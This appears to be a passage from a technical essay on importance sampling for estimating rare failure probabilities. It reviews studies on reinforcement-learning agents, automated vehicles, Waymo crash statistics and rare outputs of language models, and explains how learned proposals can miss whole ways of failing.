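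Some variance remains even with a perfect predictor, because the tester controls only the starting condition. If the agent's failure probability is at most r_max from every starting condition, then M/p² is at least 1/r_max. For example, if the agent fails 1% of the time from the most dangerous conditions, achieving a 10% relative error takes at least 9,900 trials. If every condition is equally dangerous, the best proposal is the nominal distribution, so importance sampling doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

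### Sampling from the proposal

The true r(x) is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues use the prediction r̂(x) instead. They sample by rejection, which only requires a way to draw starting conditions from the nominal distribution:

1. Draw a condition x from the nominal distribution.
2. Accept it with probability r̂(x)^α. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/r̂(x)^α to a running total.
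4. After T runs, divide the total by T and multiply by Z, the average of r̂(x)^α over a large number of nominal draws.

The importance weight of a run is Z/r̂(x)^α. Estimating Z requires many predictions but no runs of the agent. With m draws, the relative error of the estimate is at most 1/√(mZ), so if Z is 0.001, ten million draws give an error of at most 1%.

The exponent α controls how strongly the proposal follows the predictor. With α = 0, the sampler accepts everything and becomes crude Monte Carlo. With α = 1/2, it follows the square-root rule, and with α = 1, it samples in proportion to the predicted failure probability. Uesato and colleagues suggest a larger α if the predictor overestimates the risk and a smaller one if it underestimates it. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor doesn't change the proposal, so this advice can only matter for errors that differ between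 conditions. A smaller α is more cautious because the sampler then tests conditions with low predicted risk more often, in case those predictions are wrong.

For any α, errors in the predictor make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as r̂(x) is positive wherever the agent can fail.

### Results for driving and standing

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The starting condition was the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. In the second, the humanoid started in a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres.

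To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They also tried replaying the conditions in which the agent had failed during training. The first three rows of the table give medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
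| Episodes to find a failure, replaying training failures | None found | 10,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Trials for an estimate within a factor of three, crude Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Trials for an estimate within a factor of three, failure predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the median agent, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, it was 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Replaying the conditions of old failures can miss new failures entirely, since the agent may have learned to handle those conditions. This happened in driving and with one of the five humanoid agents.

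The savings in estimation were smaller, with factors of about 14 and 34, because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing, while a search has to find only one. The accuracy standard was also loose, since the estimate only had to be within a factor of three of the true value in 95% of repetitions. Crude Monte Carlo meets this standard with enough runs to expect about five failures, while an interval of ±10% takes enough to expect 384.

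Failure probabilities can also guide the choice between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Under crude testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester could only choose among them at random. Testing with the failure predictor quickly identified the weaker ones and led to an agent that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest. Measuring reliability took 160,000 episodes per agent and 231 days of processor time in total.

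### When strong agents fail in new ways

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions. They offer several replies to the concern that the predictor might miss some failures:

- Crude testing would probably find no failures at all within a practical budget, so even an imperfect predictor is a large improvement.
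- A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk.
- The humanoid predictor compares each new pose with the 32 most similar ones in its data. If none is close, the prediction moves towards 1/2, so the sampler tests unfamiliar poses often.
- The tester can run crude Monte Carlo in parallel and use its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the cost compared with crude testing alone.

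The second reply is weak, because an overestimate that applies to all conditions cancels out. The third protects against unfamiliar conditions, but not against familiar ones in which only the stronger agent fails. Suppose the final humanoid always falls from one pose in 100,000 that its earlier versions handled well. If the predictor gives this pose a risk of 10⁻⁸ and Z is 0.001, the sampler chooses it ten times less often than the nominal distribution does. The fall then has only a 1.5% chance of appearing in 15,000 trials, so the estimate will almost always omit a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, which is more than the median agent's entire measured rate. In a parallel crude test of the same length, the fall would have a 14% chance of appearing.

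The experiments provide evidence against such gaps in these two tasks. Uesato and colleagues' estimates agreed with crude estimates from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. But each predictor learned from earlier stages of the same training run. A tester who needs this method usually can't run enough episodes to make such a comparison.

### Automated vehicles with a graded score

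A driving simulator can measure how close a car came to a collision as well as whether it crashed. With this graded score, the cross-entropy method works without data from weaker agents. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the smallest time to collision during a run, which is the time until two vehicles would collide if they kept the same speed and direction.

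The tested car drove among five others on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of highway in California. The nominal distribution came from recordings of real traffic. Neural networks were trained to imitate the recorded drivers, and 404 of the networks' weights were treated as random to represent different driving styles. The proposal distribution could change these weights slightly, along with the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds. The learned proposal boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster.

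The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as crude Monte Carlo. The table shows the estimates, with standard errors, for a car that steered using camera images. Each estimate used 50,000 runs, and all probabilities are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Time to collision below | Cross-entropy method | Crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
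| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

At 0.22 seconds, the variance was about six times lower than with crude Monte Carlo, but at 0.25 seconds it was higher. Between the last two thresholds, the estimate more than doubled and its standard error quadrupled, which suggests that a few runs had very large weights. All four estimates are also below the crude ones, as one would expect if the proposal rarely generated some kinds of dangerous event. The thresholds overlap, though, so the four comparisons are not independent.

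Finding the proposal also takes simulation, which added 20,000 runs for the camera-based car. For a simpler car that O'Kelly and colleagues used to tune the method, the search took 500,000 runs and the estimate another 100,000. At the strictest threshold, 600,000 crude runs would have given about half the standard error of that estimate. The savings are more convincing when testers can reuse the tuned settings, as they did for the camera-based car.

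O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the estimated probability is only meaningful if the model of traffic is accurate. A poor model can still reveal dangerous situations, but it gives the wrong frequency for them.

### Changing traffic only at critical moments

A tester who chooses only how a run starts has little influence over a long drive, but changing every action of every vehicle makes the importance weights unmanageable. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues change the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles only at selected moments. The rest of the time, these vehicles drive as they do in recorded traffic. A neural network learns when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability.

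They train the network by reinforcement learning with a reward derived from the variance. Let g be the proposal they are training and b a fixed proposal that generates the training runs. The reward for a run is

−(f/g)(f/b) if the tested car crashes, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging the reward over runs from b cancels the b in the denominator and leaves −∫ f²/g over the runs that crash. This is the negative of the expected square of a weighted sample under g, so the proposal with the highest average reward has the lowest variance. When Feng and colleagues generated the training runs from the changing proposal instead of b, crashes became more frequent, but the method underestimated the true crash rate.

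Most moments in traffic carry no risk and add only noise to the training. Feng and colleagues' method, dense reinforcement learning, removes them from the data and connects the remaining critical moments directly. This removed 99.3% of the time steps in a related task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. The dense version learned that task, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on it.

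In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway and crashed with probability 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ under the nominal distribution. Estimating this to within ±30% took 190 million tests with crude Monte Carlo and an average of 91,000 with the trained environment, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a simulated roundabout in Germany. These counts exclude training the environment, but the same trained environment also worked for a second car model, reducing the number of tests about a thousandfold.

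In the altered traffic, 0.32% of the tests ended in a crash. If all these crashes had equal weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, so the weights must have varied considerably. The method is unbiased with respect to the simulated traffic, so the result depends on how well that traffic matches real roads, as in O'Kelly and colleagues' work.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the technique as a way to expose failures.

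### What 271 million driverless miles can show

O'Kelly and colleagues considered it prohibitive to demonstrate a vehicle's safety on the road, citing an estimate that this could take hundreds of millions of miles. The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, as of June 2026. Driving those miles is crude Monte Carlo on real roads, which needs no model of traffic.

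Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. Waymo had about 3 of these serious or fatal crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. These counts are enough to show that Waymo's rate is much lower, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone.

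An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. The study covered about 50 million miles, and Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

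These miles do not replace simulation, because they come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools miles across versions to get enough data and uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is ready. A new version has no driverless miles of its own, so any estimate of its crash rate before release has to come from simulation, closed tracks or supervised driving.

### Language models on nearly solved benchmarks

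Language models have a similar problem on easy tasks. Two models can both answer more than 99.9% of questions correctly even though one fails several times as often as the other. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure such differences. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000.

The experiment used templates made from nine school mathematics problems, with slots for names, objects and numbers, which gave roughly 100,000 versions of each problem. The nominal distribution gave every version of a problem equal probability. A model answered each version between 4 and 24 times, and it failed if its most common answer was wrong or there was a tie. The three relatively small models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

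Most failures came from a few versions of each problem. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. For example, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the Qwen model's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, which often led it to convert cups into teaspoons.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a separate probability for each value in each slot. They then mixed in a 10%, 30% or 50% share of the nominal distribution as a defensive component. The table shows some results for the 10% share and the largest number of answers per question.

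| Model and problem | Failure rate | Reduction in questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 0.31% | 17 times |
| Qwen, length of fish | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss, objects on trays | 0.11% | 4.6 times |
| gpt-oss, length of fish | 0.017% | 3.6 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.6% | None |

Most of the reductions were by a factor of 1 to 17, and the reduction by a factor of 156 was exceptional. Reductions tended to be larger when failures were rarer, but gpt-oss-20b had the lowest failure rate that Kim and colleagues estimated, 0.017%, and its reduction was only by a factor of 3.6. The size of the reduction depends on whether the failures share a few slot values that the proposal can favour. Each of the ten learning rounds also moved the proposal only a tenth of the way to its new target, so every slot kept at least 35% of its original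 distribution.

These savings are somewhat optimistic for a new user. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes for the search and reported the most efficient ones, after excluding those whose confidence intervals missed a known reference value too often. A new user would not have that value. The fruit-harvest problem also has only 81,000 versions, so a user could ask the model all of them, whereas uniform sampling with replacement would need about 100 million questions to match the precision behind the 156-fold saving. The count treats each question as one inference however many answers the model gives, so with 16 answers per question, both methods need 16 times as many inferences as the count shows.

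Despite the title, none of the measured failure rates came close to one in 100,000. The search has no graded score and learns only from actual failures, so it has the same difficulty that led Uesato and colleagues to use weaker agents. A round of 100,000 questions contains about 17 failures at a failure rate of 0.017%, but would contain only about one at a rate of one in 100,000. For several combinations of model and problem, Kim and colleagues found no failures and gave an upper bound of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate. This is the bound for a million independent trials, but their trials reused a limited pool of stored answers, so they contain less information.

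Their formula for the best proposal is also correct only for deterministic outcomes. It makes the probability of a question proportional to its failure probability. But they define failure as random, since the same question can produce a different majority each time, so the square-root rule applies instead. Using the wrong formula doesn't bias the estimate, but it requires more trials, 69% more in the example with stones and grass.

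When a model gives many answers per question, the majority is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given question, so the two formulas almost agree and the waste should be small. With only a few answers, more questions have intermediate failure probabilities. One could aim for the square-root proposal by asking each failed question several more times to estimate r(x), then multiplying that failure's weight in the search by 1/√r(x).

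## Long sequences of decisions and generated text

Kim and colleagues changed only a few slot values in each mathematics problem, so each importance weight depended on only a few probabilities. But a robot may make a hundred noisy moves in one crossing, and a language model may write thousands of words in one task. If the proposal distribution changes the probabilities of all these random choices even slightly, the importance weights can become useless.

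### How weights multiply

The weight of a run with T random steps is a product,

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T,

where wₜ is the importance weight of step t, given everything that happened before. Each factor averages 1 under the proposal, and so does the product. If the factors are independent, their second moments multiply too. Suppose each wₜ² averages 1.1. Then w² averages 1.1ᵀ, which is 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50, about 14,000 after 100 and 190 million after 200.

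Shifting normally distributed noise by only 0.31 standard deviations gives each step's importance weight a second moment of 1.1. After 100 steps, the median weight of a run is 0.0085, and the heaviest 0.1% of runs account for half the total weight. A batch of 500 runs has a 60% chance of containing none of these, and its average weight will then usually be well below the true value of 1.

A large second moment of the weights does not harm the estimate if the failing runs all have small weights. For the robot beside the wall, shifting each step by 0.6 standard deviations gives a second moment of about 8,100 over 25 steps. But 340 samples were enough, because every shift pushed the robot towards the wall and so no failing run had a large weight.

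Altering steps that don't affect the failure increases the variance of the estimate. If only the last ten of 100 steps affect whether the robot overturns, shifting each of the other 90 by 0.31 standard deviations multiplies the expected square of a weighted sample by 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300.

### Choosing each step by the risk ahead

A proposal can leave irrelevant steps alone if it takes the current state into account. Let V(s) be the probability of failing from state s. The ideal proposal for the next step is

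q*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) V(s′)/V(s).

A step that leaves the risk unchanged keeps its nominal probability, and a step that doubles the risk becomes twice as likely. This is Kollman's formula for a score that counts only the final failure. The weight of a failing run is then

w = V(s₀)/V(s₁) × V(s₁)/V(s₂) × … × V(s_T₋₁)/V(s_T).

All the intermediate values cancel, and V(s_T) is 1 because the run has failed. Every weight therefore equals V(s₀), the probability we want to estimate, however long the run is.

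In practice we have only an estimate of V, and its errors compound when they differ between states. Suppose that at each state along one path, the estimate is off by 5%, in the same direction, relative to the estimates for the states that can follow it. After 100 steps, this changes the weight by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131.

Quer and Ribera Borrell (2023), in *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same sensitivity for a particle that noise occasionally pushes from one valley of a landscape into another. Their proposal adds a force to the particle's motion. The ideal force points in the direction that increases the logarithm of the expected outcome fastest, and it gives an estimate with zero variance. The relative error of the estimate grows exponentially with the error in the force.

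V is the value function for a reward of 1 at failure, so estimating it is a policy-evaluation problem, and finding the proposal is a control problem in which the environment is the agent. Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, developed this connection in statistical physics, where researchers look for altered dynamics that make rare trajectories typical. They give each trajectory a score W, which is 1 if it meets the rare condition and close to 0 otherwise. They then look for the dynamics q that maximise the average, over runs from q, of

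log W − log(q/p),

where p and q are the probabilities of the whole run under the original and the altered dynamics. Both terms are sums over steps, so log W plays the part of the return, and the other term penalises departures from the original dynamics. The maximum equals the logarithm of the average of W under the original dynamics, so the search also yields an estimate of the rare event's probability.

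The penalty is essential because it keeps the learned policy random. One example is a random walk that must return to its starting point without ever dropping below it, which happens in about 0.16% of walks with 100 fair steps. About 2 × 10²⁷ different walks meet the condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one best step in each state, which produces a single walk, and an importance-sampling estimate from that policy would leave out all the others. With the penalty, successful walks keep their original relative probabilities.

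### Two learned proposals for an unstable pendulum

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, turned the ideal step-by-step proposal into two algorithms for testing controllers. The algorithms choose the disturbances that act on the system, such as gusts or sensor noise. In state s, the ideal proposal chooses disturbance a with probability

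q*(a|s) = π(a|s) Q(s, a)/V(s),

where π is the nominal distribution of disturbances and Q(s, a) is the probability of failing after a. The formula assumes that the disturbance fully determines the next state and that only the end of the run decides whether it counts as a failure. If other randomness affects the next state, the weights no longer cancel exactly and some variance remains.

Their policy-gradient algorithm simulates complete runs and makes the disturbances in failing runs more likely, in proportion to each run's full importance weight. Their value-based algorithm learns Q from single transitions, much as TD learning does, and fits the proposal to the formula. Both start with a looser definition of failure and gradually tighten it, as the cross-entropy method does. Corso and colleagues also use several proposals and assign each simulated run to the one most likely to have produced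 it, so that each can specialise in one way of failing.

The algorithms were tested on a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 time steps against random pushes. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The failure probability was 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ when the pushes took one of five values and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ when they varied continuously. The table gives the average size of the error, relative to the true probability, over ten repetitions of 50,000 runs each.

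| Method | Five values, one proposal | Five values, four proposals | Continuous, one proposal | Continuous, two proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Value-based | 43% | 37% | 56% | 30% |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Crude Monte Carlo (no proposal) | 99% | – | 103% | – |

The smallest errors are about as large as the uncertainty in the reference probabilities. Corso and colleagues estimated those probabilities from 5 million crude runs, which contain only about 100 to 130 failures, so the estimates have a relative error of 9% to 10%.

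With continuous pushes and one proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were on average 51% too low, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points across the ten repetitions. The proposal typically covered only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall. Adding a second proposal covered the other direction and reduced the average underestimate to 4%.

The value-based proposals each tried to cover both directions instead of specialising, probably because they learned from the same store of old runs. In early experiments, both algorithms failed when each disturbance had many dimensions, so the pendulum results don't carry over directly to a simulator with many sources of noise at each step.

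### Weighting states instead of paths

Some failure measures, such as the fraction of time that a network has too many waiting customers, depend only on how often the system is in a bad state. The path to that state then doesn't matter, and its importance weight adds unnecessary variance.

*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) applies this idea to two servers in series. The standard method speeds up arrivals until the queue reaches a threshold and multiplies the weights of all the steps up to that point. As in the earlier queueing example, a fixed tilt can produce huge weights.

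Zhao and Chen instead simulate a busier but stable system and weight each state x by

w(x) = π(x)/π̃(x),

where π and π̃ are the long-run fractions of time that the original and the busier system spend in x. In one of their busier systems, at least 16 customers are present about 35% of the time, compared with a fraction of 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the original.

These long-run fractions are usually unknown, but the weights must satisfy a consistency condition. If the busier system moves from x to x′ with probability Q(x′|x) and the original does so with probability P(x′|x), then w(x′) must equal the average of

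w(x) P(x′|x)/Q(x′|x)

over the states from which the simulation arrives at x′. Only single-step ratios appear, as in ASA. The Bellman equation links a state's value to the states after it, and this condition links a state's weight to the states before it. Zhao and Chen train a neural network to satisfy it.

The table shows the root-mean-square error relative to the true probability, over 500 repetitions of about 100,000 steps. The ranges cover three choices of the busier system.

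| True probability | Weighted paths | Learned state weights | Exact state weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57% | 19–33% | 15–17% |
| 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 186% | 23–31% | 16–20% |
| 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 324% | 45–47% | 17–26% |

The reported running times are about 10 minutes for the learned weights and 12 for the weighted paths. These must exclude training, which took more than 16 minutes. Errors in the network bias the estimate, and more simulation with the same network does not remove that bias. Zhao and Chen could detect such errors because this queue has an exact formula. The training measures violations of the consistency condition with a set of test functions, and every set without a linear function led to the wrong weights.

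### When temporal-difference estimates need no weights

Least-squares TD avoids importance weights altogether. Cheng and Weare prove that its data requirement grows no faster than n³ for a chain of n states, under three conditions:

- Every state before the event gets at least a share α/n of the starting points.
- Steps with a probability of at least c connect every such state to every other state, including those where the run ends.
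- The probability of a direct jump between two states is at most C exp(−βd²), where d is the smallest number of common steps that connect them.

The constants α, c, C and β must not depend on n. If each run lasts at most τ steps, the relative variance multiplied by the number of runs is then at most

(C/α) τ exp((log c)²/β) n³

in the limit of many runs. The average time until the event does not appear in this bound, although it can grow exponentially with n.

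The second and third conditions ensure that chains of common steps link any two states much more often than a rare direct jump does, so an error in the jump's estimated probability has little effect on the values. A lone gust violates the second condition.

The theorem describes how the data requirement grows, but the constant can be enormous. With c = 0.01 and β = 1, the exponential factor alone is 1.6 billion. The error also depends on the length of the runs, and in a slow-moving chain with 40 states, it was smallest with runs of about 30 steps. Shorter runs mostly stayed where they started, and very long ones turn the method into crude Monte Carlo.

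The theorem covers only systems whose states fit in a table. A language model has far too many states for that, because its state is everything written so far. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, chooses each token from 50,257 options, so it has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

### Rare outputs from random prompts

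A rare output can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlucky choice of words after an ordinary one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies rare outputs that come from unusual prompts. Wu and Hilton drew the tokens of each prompt independently from a fixed distribution, such as the frequencies of words in English text, and estimated how often the model gives a particular next token the highest score. They used small models with one, two or four layers. For each model and each of eight prompt distributions, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 65,536 model runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once with crude Monte Carlo.

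They compared four methods:

- **Independent-token importance sampling** tilts the probability of each prompt token according to its average effect on the target's score. It measures these effects with gradients and updates the proposal as it samples.
- **Random-walk importance sampling** moves through the space of prompts by changing one token at a time, and favours prompts that give the target a high score. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
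- **Quadratic logit decomposition** splits the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- **Gaussian extrapolation** fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition. Gaussian extrapolation was barely better than giving every target the same constant estimate. Independent-token sampling worked best in the smaller models, while the random walk worked best in the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

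The reference values came from 4.3 billion crude runs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in that many runs, so the reference for the rarest targets has a relative error of nearly 50%.

Importance sampling fails when the search cannot find a prompt that produces the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a chosen output. No search will succeed, but treating the output as random gives its probability without one. For this reason, they remain interested in methods that extrapolate from activations, even though those methods performed worse.

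Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the score was

p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which a real user would not have.

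Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also apply splitting to the model's activations, moving them through intermediate levels towards activations that produce the target token. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, splitting scored better than quadratic logit decomposition in the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods nearly tied in the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, quadratic logit decomposition could score better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting draws its activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

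### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Wu and Hilton's prompts were strings of unrelated tokens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used realistic queries and extrapolated from them without importance sampling. Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour being studied. These probabilities measure how close the model came to the behaviour even if no response in a test shows it. Over many queries, even small probabilities can make the behaviour likely to occur at least once.

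Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. They transform each probability p into the score −log(−log p), then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each one. Extending the line forecasts the highest probability in a larger set. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of that probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ in 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

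The main test used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries were requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, and the behaviour was one specific harmful answer, whose probability can be calculated directly. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

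A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the linear relationship holds. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as in the test, which is false if someone adapts queries to the model's weaknesses.

### Sampling from an altered copy of the model

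Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate the probability of a rare event in the model's random output. Their proposal is an altered copy of the model itself. The weight of an output y₁, …, y_L is the product over its tokens of

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p comes from the original model and q from the copy. Both models report these probabilities, so the weights are exact.

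The ideal copy would choose each token according to the probability that the event eventually occurs, as in the formula with V. Calculating this probability requires summing over every possible continuation. Before the first token, this probability is the number Yang and colleagues want to estimate. They therefore train the copy with a substitute quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy's next-token probabilities close to the original's.

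The penalty limits how unevenly the copy favours different versions of the event. If the event occurs in a fraction r of the copy's outputs, the relative variance of one weighted sample is

(1 − r)/r + D/r,

where D is the relative variance of the weights among the outputs in which the event occurs. With r = 0.5 and equal weights, a 10% relative error takes 100 outputs. With D = 10, it takes 2,100, although the event is just as common.

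Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and with Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. In most tests, the event was a given token appearing anywhere in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. For these events, reference values came from adding up the token's probability at each step of ordinary outputs, stopping if the token appeared. Their errors were about 1% even for the rarest events. The method being tested used only whether the event had occurred.

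The table shows how many GPT-2 Small outputs each method needed for its estimate to be within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of repetitions. The last column compares the total computation, including training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Altered copy | Reduction in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 350 | 1,750 times |
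| One token, in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 950 times |
| Three tokens in a set order, in 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in a set order, in 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | None (cost more than doubled) |

Crude Monte Carlo meets this loose standard as soon as it has a 95% chance of sampling the event at least once. With only 128 outputs after training, the altered copy's estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 15 in 95% of repetitions. For single tokens in outputs of length ten, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 Small.

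The savings were smaller for events with three tokens, partly because these events were less rare, which left less to save. The copy also has a harder task when the tokens can appear in any order, because it has to cover all six orders. If it learns only some of them, the others get very large weights but seldom appear in a finite sample.

For single tokens, the substitute signal was the average log-probability of the target token, which is closely tied to the event. To estimate how often an agent deletes important data, a user would need a less closely related signal, such as the probability that the agent issues a delete command. Yang and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggest that the method tolerates some mismatch between the signal and the event, but that the error grows with the mismatch. Their longest outputs had 50 tokens, while an agent can write thousands in one task, and each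 token multiplies the importance weight by another factor.

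## Checking an estimate before relying on it

In the pendulum test of Corso and colleagues, estimates from a single learned proposal were only about half the true probability but hardly varied between repetitions, so a user without the reference value would have trusted them.

### A missed way of failing

Suppose we want the probability that a standard normal variable X is above 4 or below −4, which is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. With a mixture of two shifted normal distributions, about 450 samples are enough to estimate this probability. Here we use only the normal distribution centred at +4, whose importance weight is w(x) = exp(8 − 4x).

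About half of the draws exceed 4, and the weighted estimate is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of the upper half alone. With 10,000 draws, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.07 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95% interval from 3.04 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.30 × 10⁻⁵, but the true value is 47 standard errors away from the estimate.

The estimator is still unbiased. A draw lands below −4 with probability 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and such a draw has an average weight of about 5.1 × 10¹⁰. Their product, 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, is exactly the missing half. If one of these draws appeared among a million, the estimate would jump to about 51,000, although a probability cannot exceed 1. This happens in about one run in 1.6 billion.

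Completing the square gives the expected square of a weighted sample:

M = exp(16) × [P(X > 8) + P(X < 0)] = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 4.4 million.

The first term comes from draws above 4 and the second from draws below −4. The true variance per sample is about 4.4 million, but the variance estimated from any realistic run would reflect only the first term. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 10¹⁷ draws, compared with 1.6 million for crude Monte Carlo.

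The variance also grows as the event becomes rarer, from about 4,000 at a threshold of 3 to 36 billion at a threshold of 5. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) proved that proposals based on large-deviations theory can behave this way. In some of its examples the variance shrinks more slowly than that of crude Monte Carlo, and in others it grows with rarity or is infinite. In all of these examples the event can happen in more than one way, and the theory's leading term ignores the less likely ways. The paper's alternative estimators give those ways explicit weight. *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) later dealt with the problem with mixtures of tilted distributions.

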